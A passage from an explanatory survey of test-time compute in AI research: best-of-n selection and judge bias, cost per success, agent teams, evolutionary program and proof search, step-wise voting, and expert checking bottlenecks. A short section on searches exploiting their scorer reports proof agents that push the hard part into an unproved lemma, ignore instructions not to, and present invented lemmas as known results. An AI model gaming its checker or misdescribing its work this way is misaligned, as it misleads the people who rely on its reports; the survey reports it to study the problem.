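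Even a judge that rarely misorders a pair can often pick a wrong attempt when correct ones are rare, because a single correct attempt has to outscore every wrong one. If the scores of correct and wrong attempts follow bell curves with the same spread, a judge that misorders 5% of pairs would pick the one correct attempt out of 8 about 80% of the time, but the one correct attempt out of 128 only about 40% of the time. In the experiments, when GPT-OSS-20B judged its own programs in pairs, the gap between its choice and coverage grew from about 5 points with 8 attempts to 11 points with 128.

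A different judge can reduce the bias. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's attempts, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% on programming. GPT-OSS-20B is the more capable model, so these gains don't prove that switching to a different model helps by itself. But a third model, Gemma-4-E4B, was about as biased as Qwen on the programming questions, yet their judgments differed on 13.9% of pairs, which suggests that combining judges could correct some mistakes.

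Larger models have the same difficulty. Gemini-3.1-Pro made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of jobs that agents carry out by typing commands, and then judged summaries of the attempts in random groups. Its choices levelled off 9 points below pass@8. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4, a perfect checker choosing among five attempts would raise the score from pass@1 to pass@5, a gain of 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1. Buvanesh and colleagues did not test how much of that gain a real judge could capture.

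### Where correct attempts get lost

Some of the selection gap has causes other than poor judgement. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the final success rate into coverage and conversion, which is the share of covered tasks where the user receives a correct attempt. Five inexpensive models each made three attempts at each of 100 programming tasks. At least one program was correct in 457 of the 500 model-task pairs.

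| How the program was chosen | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| The model reads its three programs and picks one | 376 |
| The same, but the first available program goes in if the model returns no choice | 437 |
| The program that passes most of the examples printed in the task | 453 |
| Perfect choice | 457 |

The model judges lost 81 correct solutions, and a simple rule for cases where they made no choice recovered 61 of them. Selecting programs with the worked examples that come with each task did better still without any judge, although the examples are far less thorough than the hidden tests used for grading. In the 98 cases with both correct and wrong programs, this method picked a correct one 94 times, compared with 78 for taking the first available program, so its success didn't come only from always producing a choice.

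Mathematics problems have no such examples. In 292 cases, judging with the same rule for missing choices gave 186 correct answers and a three-way vote gave 182, a difference that could easily be chance. Qwen3-Next had a correct attempt at 38 of 60 problems but submitted only 30 correct answers, because the judge chose a wrong attempt for the other eight.

All this assumes that the user can discard the losing attempts. Yang and colleagues also tested agents that work in apps, where a failed attempt may already have sent a message or changed a record. The models could therefore only compare plans before carrying one out, and this lowered average success. But many of the runs broke down before the agent had started on any plan, so the result is weak evidence about whether comparing plans helps.

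### When a checker beats a vote

Voting takes almost no compute once the attempts exist, so a checker is worth running only if it picks more accurately than the vote. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B made eight attempts at each question, then other models watched the video and picked one of the answers. On Video-Holmes's 1,837 questions, a single attempt was correct 55.6% of the time and the vote 58.9%. The best checker, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 62.0%, while coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt, was 78.8%. Phi-3.5-Vision, a much weaker model, scored 7.1 points below the vote.

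The remaining gap of about 17 points is probably larger than what a better checker could gain. Each question has six options, and eight random guesses would include the right one 77% of the time. So some of the correct answers among the eight attempts are probably lucky guesses, with no sound reasoning for a checker to recognise.

Across five sets of questions, a checker beat the vote only when the checker was strong and the vote left room for improvement. No checker beat the vote where it was already right more than about 87% of the time, and on VRBench, where the vote scored 91%, both of the strongest checkers did worse. Meeting both conditions was not always enough. On MLVU-Test, the vote was right only 73% of the time, but neither of the two strongest checkers clearly beat it, and the researchers could not explain why.

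They also asked each checker to answer the questions without seeing the attempts. On TempCompass, another of the five sets, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 beat the vote by 8 points when it chose among Qwen's answers. It scored about one point higher still when it answered the questions itself. Its apparent success at selection came from a stronger model solving the problems, and the eight attempts contributed nothing.

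## What many attempts cost compared with a stronger model or a team

A model strong enough to pick out the right attempt may also be able to solve the problem itself, so many attempts are worth buying only if they beat what the same money could buy elsewhere. The alternatives are longer attempts, a stronger model, or agents that work together. A fair comparison uses the cost per success, which includes every failure:

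cost per success = (cost of one attempt + cost of one check) / single-attempt success rate

The formula assumes that the checker makes no mistakes and that the buyer stops at the first success. Suppose a small model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time, while a large one costs $30 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time. If checking is free, a success costs $50 on average with either model. If each check costs $5, the average rises to $300 with the small model and about $58 with the large one.

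Running attempts in parallel saves time but can cost more. If each of the small model's attempts takes an hour, a buyer who runs up to a hundred one at a time, stopping at the first success, will wait about 43 hours on average. Running all hundred at once takes one hour and has the same 87% chance of success, but the buyer pays for a hundred attempts instead of about 43.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison at equal computation. On mathematics problems that a small model could already solve some of the time, extra computation when answering let it beat a model 14 times larger. On the hardest problems, using a larger model was more effective. The better choice also depended on how heavily people would use the model, because extra attempts add computation with every use, while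 training happens only once.

### Separate agents and teams

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for agents. Their 12 tasks included speeding up code for graphics chips, locating the source of groundwater pollution and attacking a web browser. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. Each agent had 12 hours, or six on the browser task. About a hundred agents working alone and about ten teams of ten attempted each task. The teams had no manager or assigned roles, only a shared forum where members could post what they had tried and how it had scored.

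Adding more separate agents soon helped less. Depending on the task, the best of 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement from the best of 100, and the best of 50 achieved 81% to 100%. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The teams' average advantage across all 12 tasks was 27%, up from 10% with ten agents in total.

More than half of that 27% comes from a single task, in which agents had to fill the gaps in a Lean proof of Carleson's theorem, a result in mathematical analysis. The best separate agent filled 19% of the gaps and the best team 55%. Without this task, the average advantage falls to about 12%. Both sides also had the same number of agents and hours, but team members used up to 2.2 times as many tokens as agents working alone.

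Wang and colleagues also ran teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and scores fell on all four when the team grew from 64 to 100. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%, and on two tasks the team of 100 did worse than the best of a hundred separate agents.

The researchers suspect that copying caused the decline. In one run, six of an agent's eight teammates resubmitted its new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good result quickly but pulls everyone towards the same approach. However, each task had only one or two runs with 100 members. The forum's index also did not show those agents every post, so a better forum might have prevented some of the decline. When teams of ten had a manager that assigned all the work, and the other agents could not talk to each other, they scored below both ordinary teams and separate agents on all three tasks tested.

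### Why ten teams can beat a hundred agents

The bell-curve formula puts the best of a hundred attempts 2.51 standard deviations above the mean and the best of ten 1.54 above it. If a hundred agents are grouped into teams of ten, and team scores have the same spread as individual scores, the teams' average needs to be only 0.97 standard deviations higher to match the best individual attempt. With a thousand agents in teams of ten, 0.73 is enough. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so there is nothing to select from and its average has to be 2.51 standard deviations higher.

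The table compares the formula's predictions with the results on four tasks.

| Task | Best of 100 agents: predicted | Best of 100 agents: measured | Best of ten teams: predicted | Best of ten teams: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the nodes of a network | 81.7 | 81.5 | 92.1 | 95.1 |
| Carleson proof | 14.8 | 19.0 | 47.4 | 54.8 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 106.9 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
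| Speeding up an attention layer on a graphics chip | 15.5 | 11.8 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

The formula picked the wrong winner on three of the 12 tasks. On the advertisement task, some agents failed badly, which widened the spread of scores. In the formula, a wider spread makes very high scores more likely, so it predicted 107 on a task where the maximum is 100. On the graphics-chip task, many agents scored just below a ceiling of about 12, so the formula again overestimated the best of them. It predicted that teams would lead by 0.8%, but they led by 40%. The measured results for teams are also uncertain, because each task had only about ten team runs, and the best of ten depends almost entirely on one team.

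The advantage of teams also depends on the model. With a hundred agents in total running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, teams were ahead on three of eight tasks. Separate agents were slightly ahead on the Carleson proof, where teams had gained most with Qwen. Teams seem to help most when a task is hard for one agent but not so hard that no agent has anything useful to share.

All 12 tasks had automatic scoring. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that without it, choosing the best team would be a separate problem.

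### Longer attempts

Wang and colleagues tested longer sessions only on the network task. The average score was 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. At the budget they considered, doubling the time would have been worthwhile only if it raised the average by about 3.4 points. Two separate agents working 6 hours each use the same 12 agent-hours, and the better of the two scored 57.6. A team of two scored 57.4, so the gain came from having a second attempt rather than from sharing. The 6-hour scores come from agents that had planned for 12 hours, and agents with a shorter deadline might have worked differently.

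Longer attempts did better in *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program that keeps a model working on one Lean proof until a checker accepts it or the money runs out. After each rejection, the model summarises its progress and continues from the current draft. The researchers tested the program on five problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One long attempt with Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Allowing up to three attempts cost an average of $202 to do at least as well. With still larger budgets, though, repeated attempts reached higher success rates.

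These five problems are a favourable sample, because each of the three systems compared had solved all of them at least once. On a sixth problem, all 16 attempts with h1 failed, although a more elaborate system solved it.

The two results may differ because persistence helps more with Lean proofs than with the network task. An agent can build a Lean proof piece by piece, and the software shows what is still missing. On the network task, most agents seem to have run out of useful changes within 6 hours.

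Better instructions can help more than extra attempts. Moalla and colleagues also compared detailed prompts with one-line prompts on six Erdős problems, with a limit of $150 per attempt. One attempt with the detailed prompts did better than six with the one-line prompts. The detailed prompts told the model, among other things, not to give up because a problem was unsolved.

### A cheaper model or a stronger one

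Wang and colleagues could run several teams of ten Qwen agents for the price of five agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. They counted $18 to $22 per Qwen agent for its share of the processors that ran the model, so one team cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. At equal cost, the best Qwen team beat the best of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks.

On the Carleson proof, eight Qwen teams reached 52.0, compared with 47.9 for five GPT-5.6 Sol agents. On the network task, three Qwen teams reached 86.9, compared with 84.6 for five GPT-5.6 Sol agents. But a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent averaged 83.0 on that task, more than Qwen could reach for the same money. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were high but varied little, so four more attempts added only 1.6 points. Qwen, the small model, became competitive on this task only once the budget covered several teams.

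The result also depends on how the researchers set the prices. When they charged for Qwen by the token instead of by processor time, it won six of the eight tasks instead of four. Neither pricing method lists a charge for checking. On the graphics-chip tasks, each agent needed its own H100 processor to time its code throughout the run, so a team of 100 needed 100 H100s for checking, compared with 40 H200s to run the model. If an H100 costs more than about $1.80 an hour, checking an agent's code costs more than running the agent. Including the cost of checking would count against Qwen, which uses many more agents. But the four tasks that Qwen won at processor prices needed no graphics chips for checking, so the omission probably doesn't explain those wins.

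On easier problems, a cheap model may be the better choice even without a team. In *Numina Fuse*, Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models attempt each of 52 lemmas (small results used in larger proofs) once. Every model solved between 45 and 52. Counting the cost of failed attempts, each solved lemma cost 4 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which solved 47, and 53 cents with Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 49. For the price of one attempt per lemma with Opus, a user could have made about 13 per lemma with DeepSeek.

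### What success costs on unsolved problems

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested models on unsolved problems. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose the set in advance from 652 open ones. He included only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The set contains 68 conjectures from 65 numbered problems. Five models made one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. An attempt counted only if a program accepted a Lean proof that the conjecture was true or false.

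A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but 68 attempts at $300 come to about $20,000, so Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost per resolution at roughly $10,000. Counting only the successful attempts would give an estimate of about $230, which is too low by a factor of more than 40.

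This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two successes. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 0.4% to 10%, and the cost per resolution could be anywhere from $3,000 to $80,000. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices at the time of the run, and the stand-in prices were about half the real ones, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost more than $540. At the real prices, the run seems to have cost about $37,000. That is about $12,000 per resolution if we include a third one, which doesn't count in the official score because it went over the $300 limit.

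Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and various settings, which brought the total to five resolved conjectures. All the attempts together, including the benchmark run, cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of the successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
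| Erdős 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Erdős 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Erdős 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Erdős 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run had already resolved the first three, so the further attempts added only Erdős 548 and Erdős 571. The model made 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures and resolved none. The roughly $183,000 spent beyond the benchmark run bought two further results, at about $90,000 each. The settings varied too much for this to be a proper scaling curve, but it fits older measurements, in which models solve a few problems almost every time and extra attempts hardly help on many others.

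The six attempts at Erdős 74 illustrate the trade between time and money. On average, each took about 11 hours and cost $159, and the fastest took 5 hours. Running all six at once and stopping when the first finished would have produced the answer in 5 hours for about $430, assuming that each attempt spent money at a steady rate.

Formal checking kept the cost of judging these attempts low, but it may make the model look worse than it is. A model can find a correct argument and still exhaust its budget while translating it into Lean. Human checking avoids this problem but becomes expensive much sooner as the number of attempts grows. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested several AI systems on ten research problems, with proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, 30 experts reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three reviewers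 for each. If each submission had been the best of a hundred attempts, reviewing every attempt the same way would have taken about 10,000 reviews.

### Announcements that leave out the failures

AI companies often do not publish the numbers needed to calculate a cost per success. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that people announce successes but not failures, and frequently leave out how many attempts they made and how much computation they used. He also said it was often unclear how much human mathematicians had helped.

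OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports results on the first set of First Proof problems, from February. OpenAI believed that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. For some problems, people picked the best of several attempts. Staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and asked it to clarify some proofs after hearing from experts. OpenAI disclosed all this and said the process was less clean than a proper evaluation, but it did not say how many attempts it made. Because of this selection and help, five correct proofs out of ten is not a single-attempt success rate.

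In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or major progress on, ten sets of long-standing problems. It estimated that the tokens needed to find these results cost roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 per result. GPT-6 Astra's two successful attempts in the Erdős benchmark cost close to that, but including the failed attempts raised the figure to $10,000.

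OpenAI described the ten results as a selection but did not say how many problems it had tried. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out the omission at the time, though he mistook the $2,000 total for the cost of each result (Willison, 2026). The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success, and said that it had not spent much on each one (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). If one problem in ten had yielded a result and failures had cost as much as successes, the cost per result, including failures, would have been $2,000 instead of $200.

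In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, the computer scientist Senén Barro compares OpenAI's announcement to a lottery winner who mentions the price of the winning ticket but not the price of the others. He says that failures change what a proof cost but don't make it less valuable.

An advisory panel had urged AI companies to reveal the model, prompts and computation behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it published 372 new results. It reported that it had attempted about 4,000 problems and gave the average computation per result, which Leech and colleagues convert into a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000 per result.

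This average covers only the successes. If each failure cost as much as a success, the cost per result would be about 11 times the average, or $1,100 to $11,000. OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the results, and counting just those raises the range to about $1,700 to $17,000. The real figure could be higher, because a failed attempt may run to its limit, while a successful one can stop early.

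## What repeated rounds of selection add

In most of these comparisons, a failure wastes a whole attempt. If a checker can judge an attempt part by part, a failure wastes only one part, which can save an enormous amount of work.

### Checking each step

Consider a task of ten steps, each of which succeeds one time in ten. If a checker can judge only the finished work, all ten steps have to go right in the same attempt. The chance of that is 0.1^10, so the first success takes ten billion attempts on average. If a checker can judge each step, an agent can repeat the first step until it succeeds, keep the result and move on to the second. Each step takes ten tries on average, so the whole task takes about a hundred. For s steps with success rate p,

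whole attempts needed = (1/p)^s

step attempts needed = s/p

Even occasional checks greatly reduce the number of tries needed. With a single check halfway, each half takes 100,000 tries on average, or 200,000 in total. With a check after every second step, the total is 500.

The agent can also run its tries at each step in parallel. With 44 tries at once, each step has a 99% chance of success in the first round, so the agent has a 90% chance of finishing the task in ten rounds. But the steps still have to happen in order, so selecting in stages reduces the number of attempts needed without removing the waiting that Trammell describes.

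The biologist Richard Dawkins made the same comparison in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to explain why evolution doesn't depend on one enormous stroke of luck. He took a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including spaces. A monkey typing at random on 27 keys has about a 1 in 10^40 chance of producing it in one attempt. Dawkins calls this single-step selection. His computer program used cumulative selection. It started from a random line, made many copies with occasional errors, kept the copy most like the target and repeated the process until it reached the target, which took 43 generations.

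The program succeeded because it could count how many letters were already right. If it could have checked only whether the whole line was correct, it would have done no better than the monkey. Dawkins acknowledged that evolution has no distant target, and neither does a researcher looking for an unknown proof. Without a target, cumulative selection works only if there is another way to measure partial progress.

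Checks on partial work also have to be accurate, because later steps build on whatever passes. If the checker in the ten-step example accepts 1% of wrong steps, 92% of the accepted steps are correct, but all ten are correct only 42% of the time.

### Programs that build on earlier winners

Evolutionary program search applies cumulative selection to computer code. A person supplies a starting program and a separate program that scores candidates. A language model proposes changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), by mathematicians who used such a system, includes a simple example. A function outputs positions for the centres of some circles, the scoring program returns the radius the circles can have, and the system keeps rewriting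 the function to make the radius larger.

FunSearch was one of the first of these systems to use a language model to produce results on open problems. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), its programs built larger cap sets (collections of grid points with no three in a line) than any previously known, and found better rules for packing items into containers. FunSearch kept several separate populations of programs to preserve variety, and showed the model more than one earlier program at a time so it could combine them.

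Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve extended the method in 2025. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists AlphaEvolve's uses, including scheduling work in data centres, simplifying circuits and making language model training more efficient. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems, and it rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved on several. AlphaEvolve can evolve the search method as well as the object it is looking for, and it often found separate search methods for the early and late phases of a problem.

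It is harder to say how much of this success comes from keeping the winners. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests a minimal version of the idea. Each round, a model proposes 64 or 512 changes to the best program so far, and the highest scorer replaces that program if it scores at least as high. The paper compares this with the same number of attempts at repeated sampling, in which every attempt starts from the original program.

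| Problem | AlphaEvolve's score | Best score with Hill Sampling | Hill Sampling compared with repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles into a square (higher is better) | 2.635863 | 2.635983 | Better |
| Erdős's minimum-overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380923 | 0.380898 | Better best result, but repeated sampling also did well on average |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | No significant difference |

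The circle result took 14 rounds of 512 attempts each. A model with only 20 billion parameters produced it in under five hours on eight graphics chips. On the overlap problem, the researchers also tried keeping an archive of good programs, favouring unusual ones, and showing the model several at once. None gave a significant advantage.

The third problem shows a weakness of building on earlier winners. The starting program searched for sets of whole numbers below 250, but the best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions. Small improvements to that program were unlikely to produce such sets. When the researchers removed the starting program, described the right kind of set in the prompt and switched models, the score rose from 96% to 99% of AlphaEvolve's.

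*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) similarly found that two simple methods could compete with purpose-built evolutionary search. One picked the best of many independent programs, and the other generated new programs from earlier ones that had run successfully. With equal budgets, at least one of the two matched or beat the evolutionary system in every setting. Changing the space of programs to search made more difference than changing the search method.

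### Evolving a proof

One program can be slightly better than another, but Lean only accepts or rejects a finished proof. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues had to solve this problem to build AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that evolves proofs (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, 2026).

Its agents write proof sketches, which are Lean files with placeholders for the missing parts. A cheaper model compares the sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and each sketch gets an Elo rating, the score used to rank chess players, from these comparisons. The system uses the ratings to choose which sketches to show the agents next. Agents can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover. *OEIS Open* (2026) adds that the system stores AlphaProof's results where all the agents can use them, so work on one sketch can help with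 another.

On Erdős 125, a question open since 1996, AlphaProof filled three of the four gaps in one sketch. The agent broke the fourth into smaller lemmas and revised them several times, and AlphaProof then proved everything that remained. The agent did not have to find the whole proof in one attempt, because Lean could confirm the finished parts separately.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full system on 353 open Erdős problems and solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years. The successful searches cost a few hundred dollars each, not counting the failed searches on the other 344. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences.

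The researchers then gave the nine solved problems to a basic agent without evolution or AlphaProof. It made 100 independent attempts at each problem, using Lean's error messages and its own notes, and solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two problems, including Erdős 125, but only about half as cost-efficient on most of the others. Some of its advantage on Erdős 125 probably came from AlphaProof, because adding AlphaProof alone also made the basic agent more efficient there.

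The choice of model mattered more. Neither basic agents with smaller Gemini models nor AlphaProof by itself solved any of the nine. Moalla and colleagues made long single attempts with the same Gemini model. On five of these problems, their success rate was higher than the full system's 76%, and their successful attempts cost $121 on average, compared with $317 for the full system. All their attempts on a sixth problem, Erdős 125, failed.

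Each of the basic agent's attempts kept a working file, tested changes in Lean and built on what had passed, so its success doesn't mean that selection in stages was unnecessary. The comparison does cast doubt on how much a shared population and ratings add, at least for a strong model that can already revise its own work.

### When a search exploits its scorer

Repeated selection can also build on the errors of earlier winners. If a candidate scores well because of a flaw in the scorer, the next round starts from that candidate and may exploit the flaw further.

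Beck and colleagues saw programs get invalid scores, so they added checks on the type and value of every output. Small tolerances cause a subtler problem. Some circle-packing searches let circles overlap very slightly, which raises the score. Two record claims published online failed the researchers' strict checker. After they shrank the circles to remove the overlap, one packing fell below their own result and the other stayed ahead by about one part in 10^15. At that precision, the order in which a computer does its arithmetic can determine whether a packing is valid.

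On problems AlphaProof Nexus failed to solve, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that highly rated sketches often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that merely restated the problem. Telling the agents not to do this didn't prevent it. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the agents had made up but described as known results. The ratings favored sketches that looked close to complete, even when the hard part was untouched. None of these sketches counted as a solution, because Lean rejects a proof with gaps.

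A strict proof checker can't correct a badly written problem, however. On two Erdős problems, the system found proofs for an unintended reading of "density". The researchers corrected the statements, and the system solved the corrected versions too. Moalla and colleagues' agent disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem, because it was missing a condition.

### A vote at every step

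When no checker exists, a vote can sometimes settle each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with a system called MAKER. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. Leading models at the time could usually handle five or six disks on their own, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

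MAKER calls a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, separately for every vote on every move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER accepts the first answer to lead every other by three votes. It discards replies that are very long or in the wrong format, since these are more likely to be wrong.

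Suppose each vote is correct with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. Waiting for a lead of k votes then gives the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model makes one error per thousand moves, its chance of getting every move right without voting is about 1 in 10^456. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per move.

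Dividing the task into single moves is essential. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, only about one answer in 22,000 would be free of errors, and two answers would rarely match in a vote.

MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most moves needed only the first three votes, though one took 18 rounds. The formula assumes that errors are independent. In an earlier test on 10,000 moves, two runs never made a mistake on the same move, but in the full task, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict. Discarding the suspicious replies removed some of these shared errors.

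The researchers supplied the strategy, so the result is about carrying out a known plan. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. Cognizant's own account of the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), names creative reasoning as the next step. In research, people seldom know the steps in advance, and if voting selects a mistake that many attempts share, every later step depends on it.

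### Training on the winners

Developers can also use the winning attempts to train the model, so that its next attempts are better. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time. Making 100 attempts at each of 1,000 such problems gives about 1,000 correct solutions. If training on them raises the success rate to 5%, the next 100,000 attempts give about 5,000 correct solutions, and a user needs 20 attempts on average instead of 100.

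Selection can compound in this way because each round starts with a better solver. Harder problems may also become solvable. If training raises the success rate on one of them from 0.01% to 0.1%, the chance that a hundred attempts include a success rises from 1% to almost 10%. But the process needs some successes to begin with. It also makes wrong results that pass the checker more common, and it can make attempts less varied.

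AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems in Lean through reinforcement learning, shows what such training can achieve and where it may fall short. Together with the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2, it solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. On its own, AlphaProof solved none of the nine Erdős problems, while a newer general-purpose model solved them all in a simple loop.

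Training a model during a search has had mixed results. Beck and colleagues used evolution strategies to adjust a model while it searched for circle packings. The average score rose, but the best score was highest with a training step size of zero, which means no training. A search needs only one exceptional program, and training for a good average can make them rarer. However, TTT-Discover, which also trains during the search, holds a slightly better result than theirs on the overlap problem. It used a much larger model, so the training may not be the reason.

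Selection can also improve the software around a model. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own tools and working methods, with Lean as the fixed proof checker. Over 15 generations, the share of unseen test problems they solved rose from 12.7% to 45.1%. The best agents had settled on a simple routine of writing a complete proof, checking it in Lean and fixing any errors. Leading models now solve almost all of the test, miniF2F, so the gain shows that the process works, but not that it can solve problems those models can't.

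### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run combined parallel attempts with several kinds of cumulative progress. It began on September 1, 2026, after staff heard a rumour that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28. Staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message agents in their own group.

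The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the motion stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI gave the two pairs to separate groups of agents so that both answers were pursued.

Staff also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can break down even without an outside force. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. The whole search took 88 hours, so this phase lasted at most about 38.

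During the run, OpenAI also replaced the agents' model with a version with more training. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this guidance and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on September 5 with a proof of versions C and D. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and verifying it.

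Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion of the roughly 300 billion output tokens used for all the problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million.

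The agents also built on human work. Quanta Magazine reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved layers of fluid motion into a flow that breaks down. Their method needed an outside force that was not smooth, which the prize problem doesn't allow. The search started from this promising partial solution, which had taken people years to find, and the remaining task was to make the force smooth.

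| Part of the run | What it added |
|---|---|
| Groups working on different problems and versions | Parallel trials |
| Messages within a group | Coordination |
| Moving agents after the Euler result | Human direction, based on partial progress |
| Passing insights between groups | Coordination, directed by staff |
| Switching to a further-trained model | A stronger solver |
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method | Earlier human research |
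| Writing and verifying the proof in Lean | Checking |

These changes overlapped, and OpenAI reported only one successful run, so nobody can tell from it how much the number of agents contributed. The final group had more agents than the Euler group, but it also had the Euler result, insights from other groups and possibly a better model, any of which could explain its success.

Related results suggest that thousands of agents are not always necessary. About 100 were enough for the Euler problem. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used several AI models to solve another version of it, which includes an outside force. Scientific American reports that their progress was slow until a breakthrough on August 15. But they had not solved the prize problem, so their work doesn't show that a small team could have solved it in the same time.

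To measure the effect of the number of agents, OpenAI would have to run groups of, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents several times each, using the same model and the same information. The agents would also have to work without access to the published proof. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, five runs with as many tokens as the original would cost more than $30 million.

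## Who checks the winning results

Someone has to decide whether a result that passes an automatic checker is right, new and useful. In mathematics a specialist reads the proof, in software a maintainer reviews the change, and in drug research a laboratory runs an experiment. These checks can take days or years, and making more attempts doesn't shorten them.

### When winners arrive faster than people can check them

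Suppose a system makes 1,000 attempts a week, each at a different problem, and an automatic checker passes 1% of them. Ten candidates a week reach the experts, who have time to check 20. If half the candidates are good, the experts accept five. With 2,000 attempts a week, they accept ten. With 4,000 attempts, the checker passes 40 candidates, but the experts still check only 20 and accept ten. The other 20 join a queue each week, and after a year it holds 1,040.

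If λ candidates arrive each week, the experts can check μ of them, and a share s of the candidates are good, then

accepted per week = s × min(λ, μ)

and the queue grows by λ − μ a week whenever λ is larger than μ.

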